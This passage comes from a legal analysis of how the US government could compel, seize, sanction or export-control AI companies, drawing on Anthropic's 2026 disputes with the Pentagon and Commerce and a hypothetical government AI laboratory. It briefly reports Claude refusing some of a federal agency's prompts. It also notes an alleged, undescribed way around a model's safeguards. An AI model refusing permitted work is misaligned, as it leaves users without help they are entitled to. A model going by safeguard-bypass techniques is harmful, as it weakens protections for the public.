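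Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favors the government. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told him that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". That seems right, because the text slightly favors the government while the history favors the company. A judge asked to decide within days, with the Pentagon arguing that the matter is urgent, might well give more weight to the text.

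### A retrained model

Removing the contract limits might not give the military a model that does what it asks. Anthropic also trains Claude to decline some requests, and changing a contract does not change that training. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A company that objected to the work would not want to help, so the Pentagon might order it to train the refusals out.

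The company's claim that the government wants a new product is much stronger here. The district court in California explained that Claude models cannot be updated like ordinary software. To change one, Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one, so an order for a retrained Claude would be for a model that did not yet exist.

According to Baker, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that the Act can compel a company to make something it doesn't ordinarily make. He thinks the text doesn't go that far. If Congress wanted to compel companies to supply unfamiliar products, he writes, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law." The major questions doctrine supports him because it requires the clear statement he finds missing.

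The government could respond by citing the Act's definition of "services", which includes the development of a critical technology item. Retraining a model could count as development. The government could also point out that Anthropic already made special models, called Claude Gov, for national security customers, so tailoring a model for the military was work it performed. Anthropic would say that it had agreed to build those models and had never offered to build one for the two banned uses. A court would probably side with the company on this, though the definition makes the government's argument stronger than one might expect.

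The closest precedent is the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help unlock iPhones. In the best-known case, the FBI wanted Apple to write software that would disable security features on the phone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California. The FBI got into that phone without Apple's help before the courts could settle the question. In a separate case, a magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request, finding that it sought authority "that Congress chose not to confer."

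The comparison only partly helps Anthropic. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an 18th-century law that lets courts issue orders to fill gaps in procedure. Rozenshtein notes that the government has a firmer basis under the DPA, which expressly lets the president compel companies to act. The comparison is still relevant because it shows judges' reluctance to read general words as a power to make a company build something at odds with its own product.

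Even a valid order might not produce a good model, because the engineers who knew how to do the retraining could resign.

The company could also object that forced retraining is compelled speech. If deciding what Claude will and won't say is like an editor's work, an order to reverse those decisions makes the company express values it rejects. The Supreme Court gave this argument some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, by recognizing that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression. Several justices doubted how far that principle extends.

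The free-speech objection looks stronger for a chatbot's opinions than for a system that steers a drone. The government would say that a model picking out a target is operating equipment. It could also cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court let Congress withhold federal money from universities whose law schools shut out military recruiters. The Court reasoned that hosting recruiters did not make a school endorse what they said. Likewise, few people would take the output of a classified military system as Anthropic's own view, particularly after the company refused so publicly. But Anthropic would have to do the writing itself, while the law schools only had to admit recruiters.

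Lin found that officials retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, but her ruling does not settle the question of compelled speech. If the government issued a DPA order without insulting the company on social media, the company would have much less evidence of retaliation.

### How a threat works without an order

The Pentagon did not need a strong legal case to put pressure on Anthropic. A threat requires no rating, delivery date or written determination, and a court has little to review when there is no order to strike down.

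A company can commit a crime by defying an order and is protected from damages if it complies. Bullock expected that a company in Anthropic's position would comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. By then the military might already have what it wanted. Several of Anthropic's rivals had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, which added to the pressure because refusing would leave Anthropic isolated. Baker said that the availability of a potential authority sometimes gives the government enough leverage.

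The threat failed against Anthropic, which was willing to risk a great deal of revenue. The company later estimated that the February 27 measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. A smaller company, or one whose managers cared less about the two bans, might have signed on February 26, and there would have been no lawsuit.

In November 2026, the Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the threat of the Act to press Nvidia's board to take back Jensen Huang. Huang had resigned as the chipmaker's chief executive on November 12 after admitting that he had been unfaithful to his wife. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* noted that the Act does not let a president make personnel changes at a private company. But an unnamed official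 told the Washington Post that it could force Nvidia to shift production toward military projects, which would cut into its profits.

The Pentagon denied the report. An official said that the conversations "never happened" and that neither Hegseth, Feinberg nor Under Secretary Emil Michael had made such a proposal (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). Huang returned on November 23, and President Trump said he had "convinced" the board himself. These accounts don't show that anyone passed a DPA threat to the board. The reported reasoning is still plausible, because the power to reorder a company's production is valuable enough to trade for an unrelated favor.

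An official could put pressure on the example laboratory's contractor without ever mentioning the charter. The official could ask the contractor to replace a director who resists military work, and hint that rated orders might otherwise disrupt the contractor's commercial business.

### What carries over to the example laboratory

If the Pentagon asked the laboratory for its best model to help select targets, the laboratory could rely on a limit enacted by Congress, whereas Anthropic had to defend limits it had written itself.

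A charter answers the complaint that officials made most often about Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and Michael's memorandum objected to terms that would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law". Because a charter is part of the law, a use it forbids is not lawful, so the laboratory could even accept the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause. The government would first have to show that the DPA overrides the charter, and objections to unelected executives would not establish that.

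The argument over "upon such conditions" also changes, because the limit comes from an act of Congress rather than a supplier's terms of sale. The major questions doctrine would help the laboratory more than it helps Anthropic, which could argue only that Congress had never clearly approved forced changes to AI models. The laboratory could add that Congress had considered military use of this particular program and banned it. Rozenshtein blames the whole dispute on Congress's failure to set rules for military AI, and a charter would be such a rule, though only for one laboratory.

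Other arguments are unavailable because the government owns the laboratory. The First Amendment protects private speakers from the government and gives a federal department no right to resist the president. The contractor would also have difficulty claiming that a model belonging to the department expresses the contractor's own values. Anthropic's due process claim would be unavailable too, because it rested on a private company's reputation and its right to compete for federal work.

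The contractor would keep both of those rights. If it publicly criticized a military order and officials then barred it from federal work, Lin's reasoning would help it. If it quietly refused and lost its Pentagon contracts, it would look more like the company that the appeals court ruled against. This matters for any contractor that also does defense work elsewhere, since the charter protects the laboratory but not the contractor's other business. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases contractors' uncertainty. The contractor could at least say that it was obeying a statute, which is hard to portray as a security risk.

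The government could also press the laboratory's suppliers to stop serving it. Amazon and Google both sell to the Pentagon and provide Anthropic's cloud computing, as Endrias and Rozenshtein pointed out, so Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic could have cut off its computing power. The government has since conceded that it had no legal basis for the ban. But Anthropic needed almost a month to get a preliminary injunction, and a nervous cloud company could drop a small civilian customer much faster.

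Anthropic could also offer to stop supplying the Pentagon, and Amodei repeatedly said that the company would help with the move to another supplier. The laboratory cannot make that offer, because it belongs to the government that wants the model.

That ownership might make a production order unnecessary. The president could tell the department's secretary to give the Pentagon a copy of the model's weights, and military engineers could retrain it on their own computers. The government wouldn't have to compel the contractor or persuade its scientists to stay. The sample charter sentence, which forbids federal officers to use "the Laboratory" for a military purpose, would probably stop the transfer if the charter defined the Laboratory to include its models. If it didn't, the government could argue that copying a file is not using a laboratory. If the laboratory had already published the weights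 for other scientists, the Pentagon could download them.

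## Seizing facilities and using inventions without consent

A company that receives a production order still runs its own business. If the government seizes the company's facilities, officials take charge of them, usually for a limited time and in return for rent. Congress has authorized seizures in several statutes, but in the leading case a president took property without relying on any of them.

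### Truman and the steel mills

In December 1951, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union announced a strike over its next contract. President Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal panel that could only recommend terms, and the union postponed the strike. In March the union accepted the board's proposals and the companies rejected them. On April 8, 1952, hours before the strike was due to begin, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running.

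Sawyer told the company presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States. Truman's order let the companies keep paying dividends but gave Sawyer control over wages and working conditions. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. Eight weeks after the seizure, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government did not claim that a statute authorized the seizure. It argued that the president had inherent power, as chief executive and commander in chief, to prevent a national catastrophe. Black replied that a commander's broad powers in a theater of war do not extend to taking private property at home to keep a labor dispute from stopping production.

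Truman had chosen not to use several statutes. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 would have let him seek an injunction delaying the strike for up to 80 days. The DPA then had a title on requisitioning property, which the government's lawyers called "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act let him seize a plant that failed to fill a military order, but he would have had to place an order first. Justice Tom Clark voted against Truman because he had not followed these statutes. Clark believed a president has independent power in a grave emergency, except where Congress has laid down a procedure for that type of crisis.

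Congress had also refused to give presidents the power Truman claimed. In 1947 it considered letting them seize plants to prevent dangerous strikes, but the House rejected the proposal by more than three to one. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that Congress had withheld the power "as though it had said so in so many words". Truman was therefore acting against the will of Congress, where presidential power is weakest on Jackson's scale.

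Frankfurter added that nobody could have defended the seizure if Congress had expressly forbidden it by law. A civilian charter can include such a ban. This would be safer than relying on a rejected amendment, because judges today give more weight to enacted words than to failed proposals.

*Youngstown* leaves open whether a president could seize facilities in a worse crisis. Justice Harold Burton declined to decide what a president could do if the country faced an imminent invasion or attack, which he noted it did not. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for the three dissenters, stressed that Truman was carrying out defense programs that Congress had approved and that he had offered to accept whatever Congress decided about the mills, but Congress had not responded.

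A trial judge ruled against the seizure on April 30, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold the same day, so the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court decided the case. The companies then got them back. A similar delay would matter for an AI company, because officials who held its data center for eight weeks could copy the model's weights on the first day. A judge could order them to delete the copies, but the company would have difficulty checking that they had done so.

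### The seizure powers Congress has granted

Frankfurter counted at least 16 times since 1916 that Congress had authorized seizures, always with limits. The table summarizes the powers most relevant to AI, as they stand in the U.S. Code under *Utilization of industry*, *Industrial mobilization* and the communications title.

| Power | Trigger | Target | Procedure | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 18 of the Selective Service Act (50 U.S.C. 3816) | The president finds that national security requires prompt delivery of goods authorized only for the armed forces or the former Atomic Energy Commission | Plants, mines and other facilities of a business that can supply the goods | An order first, then seizure if the business refuses or fails to fill it | Fair payment for goods, rent for facilities |
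| Industrial mobilization (10 U.S.C. 4882) | War or imminent war | Plants that make arms or necessary military supplies, or that an owner could readily convert to make them | An order first, then seizure if the owner refuses | Fair payment for goods, rent for plants |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act, radio (47 U.S.C. 606(c)) | A proclamation of war, threat of war, disaster or other national emergency | Radio stations and some long-range navigational devices | No prior order or refusal needed | Just compensation |
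| Section 706, wire (47 U.S.C. 606(d)) | A proclamation of war or threat of war | Facilities for wire communication | No prior order or refusal needed; the power ends within six months after the war or threat | Just compensation |

Congress renumbered the Title 10 power in a 2021 law, so older books cite it as section 2538. The U.S. Code's *War powers of President*, which a publisher last checked in April 2026, lists no change to section 706 since Congress renumbered it in 1984.

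Title II of the DPA gave the president a broader power to requisition property for defense, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group. If officials now claimed that Title I's power to allocate "facilities" let them take possession of a cloud company's data center, the company could answer that Congress had put the taking of property in a separate title and then let that title lapse.

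The government can also condemn real estate through the courts, if Congress has authorized the agency to acquire it.

### Section 18 and the limits of "articles or materials"

Section 18 is the easiest of these powers to use against a chip factory, because it requires no war or declared emergency. The president may seize a factory that tries to fill an order but misses the deadline, because it has still "failed" to fill the order. The Title 10 provision allows seizure only if the owner refuses. Section 18 orders can also take priority over all others, including government ones, so being a federal customer would not protect the example laboratory's chips.

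If an order exceeds $25 million, the president must notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days while Congress is in session. The statute lets either house disapprove the order in that time. That one-house veto is unconstitutional after *Chadha*, but a court would probably leave the notice and waiting requirements in force. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, $25 million buys 625 chips, so the delay would apply to almost any order big enough to matter for AI. The Title 10 provision has no similar delay.

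These powers would be harder to use on a data center. Section 18 covers orders for "articles or materials", and the Title 10 provision covers "products or materials". Unlike Title I of the DPA, neither mentions services, so an order for computing time would probably fall outside both. It is also doubtful that a trained model counts as an "article". In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade law meant physical things, not digital files.

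The government has a better argument if it orders the machines themselves. Under section 18, a facility counts as capable of producing goods if its owner can readily convert it to "furnishing" them. A cloud company that refused to unplug 5,000 AI chips and ship them to the Air Force might therefore risk losing the building. This stretches a law about factories, and the company could say that it uses chips and does not supply them, but the text gives the government's argument some support.

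The Title 10 provision fits data centers less well because it lets the president seize plants for manufacturing. Officials would have to argue that a data center manufactures models and that models are "necessary supplies". That reading is strained, though a judge might accept it during an actual war.

### Section 706 and the cloud

Congress wrote section 706 in 1934 for radio, and a Department of Justice (1941) memorandum discussed it as a power over wireless stations. The president could take over telephone and telegraph lines during the First World War, but that authority had lapsed, according to a U.S. Congress report on the bill that restored it. Congress extended section 706 to wire communications in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

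Commentators often describe the section too broadly. The president can suspend federal communications rules for any device that emits radiation, but can close or take over a device that is not a radio station only if it is suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles, which rules out a server. An essay in Reason argued that a president could use the section to control almost any electronic device, since nearly all of them emit some radiation. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes the section's powers as available in wartime or a national emergency, but the power over wire facilities requires the president to proclaim a war or the threat of one.

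Only the wire power could affect cloud computing. The fact-checking site Gigafact noted that some people have called it an internet "kill switch". The Communications Act defines wire communication as sending signals by wire or cable, and includes facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". The fiber links between data centers fit that definition well, but the chips that train a model do not, because they compute rather than carry messages. A president could still argue that a cloud company's network and computers form a single facility.

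Even under the narrower reading, officials could stop the example laboratory's work by closing the fiber links to the building that holds its 12,000 rented chips. The chips would still run, but the scientists could not reach them.

An owner who disputes the president's valuation under section 706 gets 75 percent of it and must sue for the rest.

### Using a patented invention without permission

The government can use a patented invention without seizing the patent. Under the U.S. Code's *Patent and copyright cases* (28 U.S.C. 1498), a patent owner whose invention the government uses without a license can only sue the United States for "reasonable and entire compensation" and cannot get an injunction. Congress clarified in 1942 that the same rule protects a contractor that uses the invention for the government with the government's consent, according to Knowledge Ecology International's *History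 of 28 USC 1498, as reported in Zoltek Corp v US*. The Congressional Research Service (1989) described the arrangement as taking a license by eminent domain, the government's power to take property for public use.

Suppose a university patents a way to train models with half as many chips, and the Air Force hires a company to use the method in a targeting system. The university can claim a royalty, and as a nonprofit it may recover its legal costs, but it cannot stop the project, even if its researchers object to that use.

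A charter that bans military use of a laboratory would not clearly prevent the military from using the laboratory's patented inventions, because anyone can read a published patent without entering the laboratory. The government may not have to pay for that use. When a contractor keeps the patent on an invention made with federal money, the government normally receives a free license to use it. That license belongs to the United States as a whole, so the Pentagon could rely on it unless the charter limited it to civilian work.

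Section 1498 also covers copyrighted work, which would include most of the laboratory's human-written code. It doesn't cover trade secrets, and it doesn't require an owner to hand anything over. A company with secret weights on its own servers could keep them there until the government used another power to get them.

### What the government would owe for a model

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. In June, the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) used this clause to argue against Senator Bernie Sanders's call for the public to reclaim the wealth of AI companies. The clause is much less of an obstacle to a military seizure if the government pays, because it requires compensation rather than forbidding the taking.

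In *Youngstown*, Justice Black noted that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover money when officials took property without authority. This was one reason for the Court to decide quickly whether the steel companies should get their mills back.

Compensation usually means the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, and courts measure it by what the owner lost, not what the government gained. For a temporary seizure, compensation starts with rent but may include other losses. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Army took over a commercial laundry during the Second World War, and the company had no other plant to serve its customers. The Supreme Court held that the government also had to pay for the lost value of those customer relationships. A cloud company whose clients left during a seizure could make the same claim.

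Anyone seeking compensation for seized model weights would first have to show that the weights are property. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that copyright probably doesn't protect them, because a mathematical process produces them without a human author. Weights rarely qualify for patents, and courts have questioned whether the Takings Clause covers patents. That leaves trade secrets, which the Supreme Court recognized as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data that pesticide makers had given to the government. A company that gives the government its weights without a promise to keep them secret would have a weaker claim.

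If the weights are property, a court still has to value them. Companies mostly sell access to their best models, not the weights, so the court would have few comparable sales to use. Suppose a company spends $400 million training a model and expects it to earn $100 million a month in profit for ten months, until a better one replaces it. If the government took the only copy, the company could claim about $1 billion in lost profits, while the government might offer the $400 million spent on training. If the military instead copied the weights and kept them secret, the company could go on selling access, and its loss might be only the $50 million the Pentagon would have paid for a license. If the copy then leaked, the loss could rise toward $1 billion.

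Congress could reduce the uncertainty by sending such disputes to an arbitrator first. Musser notes that the Court accepted a similar system in *Monsanto*. He also warns that governments can sometimes take property in an emergency without paying. The classic cases, though, involve destroying property to stop a fire or keep it from an enemy, which is very different from running a company's model for the military.

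### The laboratory, its suppliers and a nonprofit alternative

The government already owns the example laboratory, so the president would have little reason to seize it, and an order to the department's secretary would be simpler. The department would have no takings claim, because the Fifth Amendment protects private property. The contractor could claim compensation only for its own property, such as computers it owns at other sites.

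The suppliers own what the government might want. A chip maker that defied a section 18 order could lose its factory, and its executives could face up to three years in prison, compared with one year under the DPA. Few companies would risk that. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* places formal seizure at the extreme end of a range of government controls over AI companies. Late chip deliveries are more likely than a factory seizure to harm the laboratory.

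Seizure would matter more if Congress had placed the program in a nonprofit corporation that owned its data center and weights, because the president could not simply instruct the corporation's director. To take the property, officials would need a statute that covered it, would have to meet the statute's conditions, and would owe compensation. The corporation could also sue in its own name, as the steel companies did. But it could not argue, as a federal department could, that it is not a "person" whom the DPA or section 18 can reach.

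If the corporation's charter also forbade any federal officer to take possession of its facilities or weights for military use, a president acting without a statute would almost certainly lose under *Youngstown*. A president relying on section 18 would have a better case but would probably still lose. Section 18 is a general law from 1948 with no expiry date, so the government could not argue, as it could with the DPA, that Congress had renewed the seizure power after granting the charter.

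## Sanctions and export controls as a way to stop or steer AI work

Sanctions and export controls mostly block activity, by forbidding people to deal with a foreign party or to send technology abroad, whereas a production order or a seizure gives the government something it wants. Presidents base most sanctions on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which requires a declared emergency. The Commerce Department runs export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which doesn't require one. In June 2026, Commerce used its export control power to take two of Anthropic's AI models off the market in a single evening.

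### How IEEPA works

IEEPA grew out of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, a First World War law to control dealings with enemies. Congress later let presidents use that law in peacetime emergencies, and they relied on it for Cold War sanctions, limits on foreign investment and a tariff. Congress passed IEEPA in 1977 to limit these powers, according to *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), a history written for Congress. By January 2024 presidents had declared 69 emergencies under the new law, and 39 were still in effect. The early ones targeted foreign governments, but later presidents also used IEEPA against terrorists, hackers and people connected with the International Criminal Court.

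Before using IEEPA, a president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and declare a national emergency over it. Each new threat requires "a new declaration of national emergency", according to the text published by OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions.

Section 1702 in title 50 of the U.S. Code then lets the president "investigate, block during the pendency of an investigation, regulate, direct and compel" or "nullify, void, prevent or prohibit" many kinds of dealings in property, including acquiring, holding, using, transferring, importing and exporting it. The power covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest." Treasury's rules count indirect interests too, so a British foundation that paid for part of a climate dataset might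 well have an interest in it.

Treasury usually imposes sanctions by putting a person or organization on a list. Banks must then freeze the target's property in the United States, and Americans may not deal with the target without a license. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that presidents have also sanctioned people and groups inside the country, and that critics call the result a "financial death sentence". A target can sue. Judges usually defer to the executive on national security, but they can strike down a listing that the government has not reasonably explained, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Limits of IEEPA's Designation Authority* (2025).

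### The tariff decision

In 2025 President Trump became the first president to use IEEPA to impose tariffs. He declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit, then taxed imports from nearly every country. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

Chief Justice Roberts wrote that to "regulate" imports does not ordinarily mean to tax them. The government could not name another statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

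Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion, so it is not binding precedent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the ordinary rules for reading statutes were enough. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, dissented because he thought IEEPA clearly authorized tariffs.

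The six justices' split over the major questions doctrine may matter less than it seems. Gorsuch complained that Kagan's appeal to context looked remarkably like the doctrine. She too gave weight to the absence of any earlier president who had claimed this power under IEEPA, and asked whether Congress was likely to have granted it. A president who claims another new power under the law should expect all six justices to ask about that power's history.

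The Court's ruling does not threaten ordinary sanctions. The Court cited the blocking of diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone as a normal use of IEEPA, and a president who froze the assets of a foreign AI company would be doing much the same. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm* emphasizes that all nine justices treated the dispute as a question of what Congress had authorized. But the government had conceded that presidents have no power of their own to impose tariffs in peacetime. It would concede much less in a case about, say, a foreign intelligence service stealing model weights, because presidents have some constitutional powers over foreign affairs.

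### Whether "direct and compel" can force work

A president could go further and rely on the words "direct and compel" to put private property to government use. IEEPA doesn't mention tariffs, but it does mention compelling and the "use" of property. Suppose a Norwegian fund has lent money to the example laboratory's cloud company, with the company's data center as security. The fund then has an interest in the building and the chips. Read literally, IEEPA would let the president compel the company to use them for an Air Force project.

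Past use of IEEPA suggests a narrower meaning. In January 1981, as part of the deal that freed the American hostages in Iran, President Carter ordered banks to transfer frozen Iranian assets. The Supreme Court upheld that order under IEEPA in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). The order made banks hand over property that belonged to someone else, but it did not require anyone to build anything. The Court also held that IEEPA's text did not authorize the president to suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, though the Court upheld the suspension on other grounds.

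The reasoning in *Learning Resources* also favors the narrower meaning. The majority described each of IEEPA's verbs as a way to sanction foreign actors or control Americans engaged in foreign commerce. Making an American contractor write targeting software is neither. The scientists' labor is not foreign property, even if the machines they use are partly foreign-owned. Congress put the power to compel production in the DPA, with detailed rules, and a court would hesitate to read the same power, without those rules, into a sanctions law.

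The power to "direct and compel" would probably let the government force the laboratory's contractor to hand over a foreign partner's dataset, or make the cloud company transfer chips that a foreign firm owned, but probably not force anyone to work with the data or the chips.

### Information, and the power to confiscate

An exemption in IEEPA known as the Berman Amendment matters a good deal for AI. It bars presidents from using the law to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of informational materials such as publications, films and artworks, in any format. Treasury applies the exemption only to works that already exist, so an American can import a finished Iranian novel but may need a license to commission a new one.

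In 2020, President Trump tried to ban new downloads of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. A federal judge blocked the ban because it would probably have restricted informational materials and personal communications, both of which IEEPA's exemption protects. *TikTok v. Trump and the Uncertain Future of National Security Based Restrictions* (2023) describes the order and the lawsuit that followed.

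No court has decided whether model weights are informational materials. They resemble a publication because they are a file of numbers that anyone can copy, but people run them on a computer rather than read them. The exemption also leaves out some exports that the government controls for national security reasons, so a president would have a second argument for restricting the weights if they were dangerous enough.

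IEEPA normally lets the government freeze property without becoming its owner. Since 2001 it has also allowed confiscation, but only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked by a foreign country or foreign nationals. The president can then take property from foreign persons, organizations or countries that he determines planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. If a government at war with the United States owned a data center in Virginia, the president could take it and give it to the Pentagon. He could not use this power to take property from an American contractor or from a foreign partner that had nothing to do with the hostilities or attack.

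### Export controls without an emergency

Export controls used to depend on emergency declarations too. The older export statute lapsed in 1994 and, after a brief revival, again in 2001, and presidents kept its rules in force by declaring emergencies under IEEPA. The Export Control Reform Act ended that arrangement in 2018 by giving the executive permanent authority to control exports.

| | IEEPA | Export Control Reform Act |
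|---|---|---|
| Declared emergency | Required | Not required |
| Main agency | Treasury | Commerce |
| What it controls | Dealings in property with a foreign interest | Exports of goods, software and technology, including some releases to foreigners in the United States |
| Protection for information | Informational materials, under the statute | Published software and technology, under Commerce's rules |
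| Review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agencies | Available | Mostly excluded |
| Maximum prison term for a willful violation | 20 years | 20 years |

Commerce could amend the exception for published software, which it wrote itself, but only Congress can remove the protection for informational materials, because it is part of IEEPA. A company that objects to an export control can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded its statutory powers, but it generally cannot argue that the decision was unreasonable. The maximum prison sentence is 20 years, compared with one year under the DPA, so few managers would ignore an order while their lawyers contested it.

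The Commerce Department usually controls an item by putting it on a public list. It can also require one company to get a license for a particular export by sending it a confidential "is informed" letter, without first giving public notice or holding a hearing.

If an American company gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the Commerce Department treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The rules do not treat American citizens or permanent residents as foreign nationals.

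### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public days before the Commerce Department acted. Mythos 5, offered to a smaller group, was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce ordering it to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal charges if Anthropic did not comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

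Anthropic shut both models off for everyone, Americans included, rather than try to sort its users by nationality. It left its older models running. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the case as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm warned its clients that any internal tool connected to the models could stop working.

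The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It added that because other public models could find the same flaws, applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by statute.

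Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) noted that Commerce had still not explained why it imposed them. Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons therefore comes from Anthropic. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argued that the shutdown hurt people who defend computer networks by depriving them of a tool for finding flaws.

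### Whether using a model counts as an export

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. It was an "is informed" letter in which Commerce cited two legal grounds. One is a rule on exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls for emerging technology.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds several problems with this. The military intelligence rule concerns a short list of countries, while the letter covered foreign nationals from every country, and Commerce did not identify any intelligence use of the models. A deemed export also requires someone to release technology or source code, but a person who types a question into Fable gets an answer and never sees the weights or the code. Commerce had treated cloud computing as a service outside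 its export rules, and had explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release.

Commerce could reply that answers can leak the technology. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic had itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But under the rules, giving a foreign national in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work out its source code. The essay's comparison is good because distillation is similarly laborious.

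Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, took a more favorable view of the government's legal authority, calling it plausible. He has also suggested that individual answers could count as controlled technology, for example if they explained how to make a controlled item. But the letter named the models, not particular answers. A legal technology company sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Fable is informational material. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

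The Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's two newest models for more than two weeks on a legal theory that no court had tested. Anthropic obeyed the same evening, and a court case would have taken longer than the shutdown.

### Pre-release testing and the chip rule

In the same month, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework under which AI companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had still not published the framework by October. Outsiders did not know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether a company that takes part can share its models with other governments.

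Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system, which seems fair. OpenAI, for instance, initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A company can decline to take part, but after June 12 it knows that Commerce can send it a letter on the evening of its launch, and thirty days of voluntary testing will seem less burdensome than that.

Commerce's next step had a stronger legal basis. A rule from November 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese AI companies had been renting American chips in other countries without importing any. Controlling the chips lets Commerce restrict this remote use without having to prove that answering a question over the internet is an export.

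The chip rule would affect the example laboratory only through its cloud supplier. If the supplier serves large Chinese customers from a data center abroad, it may have to choose between those customers and its next shipment of chips. The laboratory might benefit if the supplier dropped those customers and had more computing power to rent out. But Commerce could write a similar rule about customers in other countries, including the laboratory's partners.

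### The laboratory's staff, partners and weights

Suppose the laboratory has 240 scientists, 80 of whom are foreign nationals without permanent residence. It works with a Canadian institute and a Chinese university on a climate model, and it plans to publish the model's weights next month.

Commerce could send the contractor a letter requiring a license before any foreign national receives the weights. This letter would have a better legal basis than the one to Anthropic, because the scientists handle the weights themselves. The contractor would have to shut 80 foreign nationals out of the project at once. The other 160 people could keep working, since the contractor knows its employees' nationalities far better than Anthropic knew its users'. But if the 80 included the only engineers who could run the training software, the work would stop anyway.

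The laboratory's plan to publish gives it a defense against export controls. Commerce's rules exclude the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish and are free to publish, so the foreign staff could argue that the controls do not cover the model. But the laboratory belongs to a federal department. If the president told the department's secretary to forbid publication, and the charter did not guarantee it, the scientists would no longer be free to publish. The exclusion would then probably no longer apply, and both the weights and the foreign staff could be subject to export controls.

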